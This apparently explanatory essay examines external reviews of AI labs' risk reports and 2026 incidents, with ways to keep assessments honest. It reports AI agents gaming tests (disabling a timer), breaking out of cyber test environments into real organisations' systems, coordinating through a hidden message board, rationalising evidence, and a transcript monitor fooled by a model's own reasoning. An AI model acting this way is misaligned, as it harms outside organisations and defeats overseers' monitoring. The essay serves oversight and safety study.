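Claude's general verdict that the section was candid deserves little weight. One of the questions in the report was whether Anthropic's models have hidden bad intentions, and a model that had them could not be trusted to review the answer. Even a well-behaved model may share its developer's blind spots, and Anthropic chose the reviewer, the instructions and the files. Claude's specific criticisms deserve more weight, because Anthropic's staff could check each of them against the record, and the company conceded that they were fair. thezvi thought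 the August report was moderately good news, assuming Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of what it knew. Readers of Claude's review at least learn that one important incident is missing.

The disclosure about the rating is also useful because a single word such as "low" doesn't show whether everyone agreed on it or half of those involved thought it was wrong. Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The disagreement among senior staff suggests that the rating was undecided at some stage, which is a modest sign of inquiry.

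Claude's task was to compare a draft with internal records and point out discrepancies, which is closer to fact-checking than to estimating a risk. A model that can read thousands of messages in 24 minutes may be very useful for finding omissions, even if it judges their importance poorly. People would still have to decide whether a data filter's repeated failures should change the risk rating.

### Assessing four companies directly

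All the reviews so far started from an argument Anthropic had written. A reviewer can then find a missing premise or a bad survey, but the company has already chosen the question and most of the evidence. METR took a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

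Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their full chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and after the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose, it wrote the public report. METR examined the companies as a whole, without tying the work to a particular model's release.

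METR chose its own question and examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered means, motive and opportunity separately. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

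The report also contains observations of how models behave. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR asked a model to make a program faster, and the model disabled the test's timer so the program only appeared fast. Once one programming task was hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on it in about 80% of attempts. Cheating on a programming test is very different from sabotaging a company, but it shows that a model may knowingly act against its instructions.

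METR's finding is compatible with its agreement, during the same weeks, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. A small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is not a catastrophe, and the companies' internal models may also have been more capable than Opus 4.6. But the two statements give a reader different impressions of how much room for error is left. Anthropic asked how likely a catastrophe was, and the answer would have been "very low" for almost any model of the time. The answer to METR's question, how far an agent could get, can change gradually from one assessment to the next, long before a catastrophe happens.

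### Who invited the reviewers and what they could not see

Anthropic invited METR to review its reports and decided what METR would see. METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman, so it lacks the motive that Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants that paid them. But it does need companies to keep giving it access. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that its wish for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Similar choices probably affect many other reviews, though few reviewers admit to them.

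METR had unusual access but still had to take a good deal on trust. During the pilot review, METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other employees privately, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the models. In its later reviews, METR found the redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report reasonable, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the survey questions and other private evidence out of the February report.

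A confidentiality agreement covered all three reviews of Anthropic's reports. In 2026, because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It never did, and METR made only one change at the publication stage, rewording a minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Still, reviewers who know that a company can suppress their work may choose milder words without being asked. METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

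Reviewers can also work without access to private evidence, though they will know less. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes how six people examined a safety case from Google DeepMind, each for about a day a week over three months. The company clarified what its main claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little involvement. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their own concerns, which made it less likely that one confident colleague would decide what everyone noticed. A team like this can find gaps in an argument, but it could not have discovered that a company's first answer about its training was wrong, or that one of sixteen employees had never answered the question.

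The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. But any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company began, disliked what METR was finding and withdrew.

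## What incidents revealed that the reports had missed

Outside reviewers depend on what a company knows and is willing to show them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each learned that something had been going wrong in its own operations for weeks or months. Every risk rating rests on premises, for example that a safeguard is switched on or that staff would notice a model misbehaving, and an incident can prove a premise false. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't directly contradict a rating such as "very low", which refers to the risk of catastrophe.

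It then helps to know why the company relied on that premise. Perhaps nobody imagined the hazard, or people thought of it but assumed it could not happen, or somebody saw it happening and did not understand it. A longer list of threats might help with a hazard nobody imagined, but not with a warning that staff saw and dismissed.

### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, said that roughly 50,000 people had access and that there were about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less expert attackers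 in its threat models.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic received no reports of suspicious conversations from these platforms, and would have received none even if the contractors had been misusing the models every day.

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The company later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had written threat models for the hazard, run trials and built the classifiers, but its specialists had not thought of this place where the hazard could arise. They could have tested the classifiers perfectly and learned nothing about conversations that never passed through them. Even if everyone who worked on the February rating was sincere, on this point it had the defect of a ritual assessment, because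 it would have been the same whether the filters on those platforms were on or off.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

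The check is more convincing for the 62 than for the red-teaming. Anthropic thinks someone who wanted a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, and such a person's requests would have looked like ordinary work. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all 34 about one time in twenty. Real misuse was probably rare or absent, but a sample of 30 is too small to establish that.

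Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and places it in the category of known weapons, not new ones. Anthropic treated the apparent absence of harm as partly luck. It could easily have used that absence to defend the old rating, which is roughly how participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments reasoned about near misses. Anthropic added that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound, because whatever allowed one gap to stay open for eleven months may have allowed others.

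Anthropic learned of a separate failure on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider told it that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. They had been able to use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but had not detected it on its own.

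### A connection that nobody checked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. thezvi mistakenly wrote as though the models had had unintended internet access in all 141,006 runs.

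The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access. But the test environment, which belonged to an outside company called Irregular, had an open connection that neither company knew about. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

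Here people had assumed that the hazard was absent. Anthropic had thought about internet access, since its instructions included a sentence on it, but nobody checked that the sentence was true. Both companies seem to have relied on the environment being set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely depended on this single layer of defence.

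US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Dario Amodei about the incidents on 10 August, received a reply two weeks later and found it insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) pointed out that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for roughly three months. He saw nothing in the reply to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

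Anthropic's description of its monitoring supports this criticism. The company had expanded its oversight of AI agents during the spring, but wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have a slightly less than even chance.

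Casar listed many questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including:

- how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment;
- whether anyone had warned the company about such an incident;
- whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs;
- whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

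The most important question for judging the earlier assessments is whether anyone had noticed strange network traffic. If nobody had looked at the logs, the companies had merely assumed there was no hazard, and they had also missed a warning if somebody saw strange traffic and did not investigate it.

On 9 September, a week after Casar's second letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. In July the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

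In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems during a test. Anthropic later released the model, rated its risk of sabotage as very low and gave the report to METR, which agreed with the rating. Neither organisation knew about the incident at the time, so neither could take it into account, although the evidence was in Anthropic's own files. Knowing about it might not have changed the rating, because the model had first tried to abandon its task and been unable to, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that the incident was no worse than the other three.

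### How Anthropic changed its mind about the models

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

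By September the company had studied the transcripts more closely. It had also restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they were given, to test whether they would act differently.

| Model | Anthropic's reading in July | Anthropic's reading in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was real but continued, in some runs reasoning that it must be part of the exercise | Almost never questioned whether it had permission; attacked much less often when given clues that it did not |
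| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet, then talked itself back into believing in a simulation | Explained away strong evidence; clearer hints barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Realised the target was real and stopped, a hopeful sign | May have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns |

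Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. The faults are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic had seen both faults before. Earlier system cards described a model that rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation and another that searched for users' credentials without permission. But Anthropic hadn't understood how far its models might go. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed this, partly because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly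 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. So a test could detect the behaviour once somebody knew what to test for, although a simulation can't establish how often a model would act this way on the real internet.

The experiments also weakened Anthropic's argument in its August risk report, as summarised by thezvi, that a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. thezvi doubted that a company that had overlooked the test incidents could be sure of noticing. In September Anthropic tested the report's monitoring system, which uses another model to read transcripts after the event. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident and would probably have missed it. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the figure rose to about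 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the incident as if nothing real was at stake. The monitor would have caught the other two incidents, though in one case probably only because the model had written that it was causing harm.

A misconfigured connection cannot explain all of the incidents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented those in the runs it reviewed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models, because the same partner had built all four tests. But the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in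 ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is far higher than six in 141,006, but the two aren't comparable, because the tasks differed and many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may never have had a working connection.

The August report listed eight pathways to catastrophe, most of them involving a model that deliberately undermines an organisation, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. thezvi objected that this leaves out harm a model does incidentally while pursuing an ordinary task. A company's success against the eight listed threats is also weak evidence about unlisted ones, because its staff have worked on those eight in particular.

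### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI's case is more about a series of staff decisions than a published rating. In July 2026 its models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to two earlier occasions when staff had noticed related behaviour. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes both occasions and a third.

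| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance had still not reached the leaders of incident response in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the message board and moving around the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
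| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | They stopped the test and connected it with the Hugging Face breach the next day |

Agents were back on the public internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and they compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote that in early July even the existence of the message board was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although one team had seen an agent using it in May and responders had found it again in June.

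People had already seen this hazard, so they did not need more imagination or another test to find it. They failed at what Weick calls sensemaking. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist may see a noisy test attacking only its own surroundings, while an alignment researcher may see agents cooperating in a curious way. Neither would necessarily recognise that the agents were preparing to break into another company. On 5 July, staff repaired the failed service, much as Argyris and Schön's thermostat corrects the temperature, but they resumed the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing.

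Hindsight makes these decisions look worse than they may have seemed at the time. Companies test cyber capabilities by asking models to attack targets, so an alert about an attack during such a test is unsurprising on its own. To judge the advice of 27 June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts had proved harmless. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, concentrated on the agents, so the account of what people at OpenAI saw and decided comes mainly from the company.

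Anthropic's staff also dismissed warnings, in this case about training. The company trains models on large numbers of "environments", automated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. If a task is broken or easy to cheat, the model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

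Someone with a long queue of warnings, many of them wrong, may come to expect that the next one will be wrong too. Dismissing it is also quicker than accepting it, which means more work for a colleague and perhaps a delay. Anthropic did not publish the number of dismissed warnings, so outsiders can't tell whether these were a few mistakes or a habit.

It is also unclear how much harm the dismissals did. Flaws in Anthropic's training environments are at most a plausible contributor to the July incidents. Anthropic suspects that they did contribute, and tested this by training a model on 80 environments it knew were flawed. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems in ways the released models did not. But the company's later investigation found no definite cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of that reasoning had not become more common as training went on.

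Anthropic made a related discovery that has clearer consequences for the risk reports. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished models for what they wrote in their chain of thought. METR had asked about exactly this in 2025, because such training makes the chain of thought a less reliable guide to a model's intentions.

### Failure and disclosure

Critics can fairly say that the assessments failed where readers most needed them. The filters were off, the supposedly sealed test environment was open, and staff missed what they were supposed to notice. The companies also started looking largely because of outside prompts. An outsider reported the contractors, OpenAI's disclosure set off Anthropic's search, and preparations for METR's investigation turned up the January incident. OpenAI's own alert uncovered the activity on 19 July, but contact with Hugging Face, which had already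 announced a breach, helped OpenAI recognise what its models had done.

But readers know about most of these failures only because the companies described them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, leaving aside any legal duty to report them. It also lowered its own February grade when the evidence of harm was slight, and withdrew an explanation of the July incidents that had been more favourable to its models. OpenAI had less choice about admitting to the breach, but an outsider would have struggled to discover what one of its teams had seen in May. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its filters. As with Edmondson's nursing units, the lack of a reported gap may mean either that a company has none or that it hasn't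 looked for one.

Both readings can be right, because a company can be honest about the problems it finds and still miss others. The incidents are a reason to put somewhat more trust in Anthropic's reports of faults, but somewhat less in its arguments that it would have noticed a fault. Much of the August case on misalignment consisted of such arguments. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", but it did so before it had finished studying the incidents.

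The candour also had limits. Casar complained that because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could check its claim that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and tested those safeguards against the three incidents it disclosed in July. It found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. This answers part of the complaint, although the company was again testing its own product.

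METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Interviews with those employees could establish whether anyone noticed the open connection before July, which cannot be learned from the risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal text of the August report, so it could examine the report's argument but could not reveal that a premise was false.

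For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A mistake about that threshold would not have set off a security alert or given an outside company reason to complain, so it could have gone uncorrected indefinitely if nobody had been able to check the data.

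## Which arrangements keep a company asking

METR could disagree with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold only because Anthropic chose to give it the data. Other arrangements can also keep assessments honest, and some depend less on the company's goodwill. The table rates seven of them by the strength of the evidence that they make assessments more accurate or more likely to change a decision. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, banks and other industries, so all the ratings are less certain for AI.

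| Arrangement | Cause of ritual it mainly addresses | Evidence that it helps | Use in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal critics with access and standing | Defensive habit | Moderate | Anthropic has a team for this |
| Triggers written before testing | Commitment to a launch | Moderate | Common, but often vague |
| Protected reporting of anomalies | Defensive habit | Strong for getting more reports, weaker for preventing harm | California requires a narrower version |
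| Searches of old records | Too little attention | A few clear successes | Anthropic, after a rival's disclosure |
| Reviewers the company neither picks nor pays | Search for legitimacy | Strong | Government testers come closest |
| Short documents by people who do the work | Search for legitimacy | Mixed | Staff write the reports, but they are long |
| Authority to stop | Commitment to a launch | Weak | Senior officers and some automatic monitors |

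### Critics with access and standing

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the pilot sabotage report with access to the same information as its writers. Anthropic also asked the team and METR whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. Reviewers with this much access can discover that a test is missing, which is hard to do from the finished text alone. Such a team also counters the habits that Argyris and Schön described, because its job is to raise awkward subjects.

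Access achieves little if managers can ignore the critics. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the standing of risk managers at large American banks, partly by whether the chief risk officer was among the bank's best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. However, cautious banks may be more likely to promote their risk managers, so the managers' standing may not have caused the difference.

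Internal review becomes a ritual when the writers answer every objection by adding a sentence and carrying on. Someone inside the company could check for this by counting how many of the past year's objections led to a new test or a different decision. Nemeth's experiments suggest that a company should choose critics who really disagree, such as the dissenting grader in the imaginary biology trial. She would have standing if the chief executive had to answer her in writing before the launch.

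### Triggers written before the test

A trigger names a possible result and commits the company to a response. Weick argued that people look for reasons to defend a choice they have made in public. A trigger uses this tendency, because the executives commit to a possible delay before they commit to a launch date.

Medicine has some of the best evidence. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials funded by the American government's heart institute. Researchers found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later. Around 2000, they had to start registering their main outcome in advance. This probably made it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards, though better standard treatments may also have made new treatments look less impressive.

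Registration can become a ritual too, if nobody compares the plan with the result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, and in 58 of them found discrepancies that they thought needed correcting. Someone who didn't write an AI company's risk assessment should therefore compare it with the registered plan and publish the comparison.

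OpenAI had to apply such a trigger to Astra in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that level, so it slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This is fairly good evidence that the trigger works, because OpenAI acted on a preliminary result when it could have asked for more tests first.

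thezvi no longer reads such triggers literally. The blogger expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. Both responses may be sensible, but then an outsider can't predict from the policy what a company will do. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to need much better reasons when a decision is pending, and to bear some costs even for rules they have come to think are foolish.

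Numerical triggers leave less room for argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. But a developer could still do so, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

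### Protecting people who report something odd

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, soon set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who sent it, and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation,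 even if the FAA learns of it from someone else. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

Protecting people who report mistakes can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic service, wrote that the service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The mistakes had presumably been happening all along. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, and because people choose what to report, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is.

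Suppose ten employees of an AI company notice the same odd behaviour. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the company has a 40% chance of hearing about it. If protecting people who report raises each person's chance to 20%, the company's chance rises to 89%. The individual chances are invented, and the company's chances are calculated as if people decide independently. If all ten think nobody will listen, the company may hear nothing.

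California already requires something similar. According to Kodama and Chen, large developers must let employees who assess or manage risk report dangers anonymously, and must update whoever made a report every month on the investigation. Companies may not retaliate against these employees for going to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate, and must tell their workers about this protection every year.

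These rules are mainly for people who think their company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger. The OpenAI team that saw an agent using an improvised message board in May might have thought it was just odd. Aviation's system also collects minor oddities like this, because analysts who read many of them may see a pattern that no single pilot could. It also works across airlines, whereas rivals learn nothing from an AI company's internal channel. If an outside body had passed on an anonymous warning about agents reaching the internet, Anthropic might have checked its own test environments sooner.

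Anonymity is hard to preserve when only five people know about an experiment. A reporting system can also become a ritual, as it did at Mid Staffordshire, and a monthly update can turn into a form letter. The people who run the system need enough time and authority to follow up on reports, or employees will learn that reporting makes no difference.

### Looking through old records

Searching old records can find problems that nobody noticed, and it doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to speak up. AI companies are well placed to do this because their models leave transcripts. Anthropic found all four of its cybersecurity incidents this way. It also ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own isolation tools. It did find several faulty settings that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in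 elsewhere. The company could then fix these settings before they contributed to anything worse.

The weakness of Anthropic's searches was their timing, since a company that searches only after a rival has been embarrassed will usually be late. A fixed schedule would help, but staff might then run the same search every quarter and take comfort when it finds nothing. Letting an outside reviewer choose some of the questions would reduce this risk.

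A company can also test the search itself by hiding, say, 20 transcripts of known incidents among the others and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds all 20, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of similar cases. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts, and a test like this might have revealed this if some of the planted transcripts had been in that set. The result would still apply only to incidents like the planted ones, which was METR's objection to exercises that use obvious faults.

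### Reviewers the company neither picks nor pays

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution much more accurately when the plants did not choose or pay them and someone repeated part of their work. No frontier AI company has an arrangement that fully matches these conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest, since the British government funds it, but it needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models in depth. The European Commission can evaluate models on its own authority.

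Companies have recently brought reviewers into their offices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

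OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of reviewers but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

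The condition about conversations could matter a good deal because many of the most useful facts about an assessment, such as whether anyone considered delaying a launch, may exist only in people's memories. If someone refused to confirm, readers would at least know that something is missing.

Reviewers inside a company can see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach happened long before any release, and that risk often depends on a company's procedures as well as its model. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument, but OpenAI's technical report supports it with evidence that staff saw warnings but missed their significance.

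Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The conclusion is too strong, because METR's questions have already led Anthropic to correct its account of how it trained a model. But the objection about access is serious, because a reviewer who can lose access has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody mentions it.

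Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside banks. The supervisors have an advantage over METR because they work for a regulator and a bank can't remove them. But they may still become too comfortable with the banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating reviewers would reduce this risk, though new ones would need time to learn how a company works.

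Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could be an independent party that requests reviews. The Next Web noted that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR has since reviewed two sections of that report, apparently as part of its existing work with Anthropic, so it remains unclear what would lead the Trust to act. Authors may still be more careful if they think the Trust might request a review, but that becomes less believable with each report for which it doesn't. The Trust could commission a review of one randomly chosen section of each report, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated a random share of the auditors' readings.

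### Short documents by people who do the work

Haddon-Cave's SHAPED principles call for short documents and a larger role for front-line staff. Anthropic's specialists already write its risk reports, but the August report is 186 pages long by thezvi's count. Long reports can still leave things out. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei, who admits of the company's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

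The surgical safety checklist is a useful test of short documents because researchers have measured death rates before and after hospitals adopted it. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use such a checklist, and David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied the results at 101 of them. The hospitals reported almost complete use, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Ontario's rate was lower to begin with, so its hospitals had less room to improve. But some teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist was meant to prompt, as happened with the "Take 5" forms in Australia.

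A short summary would probably help the imaginary company's executives, provided the person who ran the trial writes it. It could state the worst unresolved risk, the weakest evidence and the result that would have delayed the launch. The company should still keep the long chapter for reviewers who want to check the work, because inconvenient findings are easier to leave out of a short document.

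### Authority to stop

Every worker on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work. In April 2010 the crew kept working despite several warnings, and an explosion killed 11 people. Giving everyone this authority costs a company almost nothing if nobody uses it. A worker who stops the job risks the embarrassment of a false alarm, and if the stop does prevent an accident, usually nobody can tell.

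At AI companies, formal authority is mostly at the top. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves internal use of models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, executives can reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. But the people who first see something wrong are usually much more junior. During the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop.

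A company can make stopping a test automatic, so that nobody needs the courage to do it. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anyone who wants to restart the test has to explain why. The classifier works only for events it was trained to recognise, and if false alarms are common, staff may start restarting tests out of habit.

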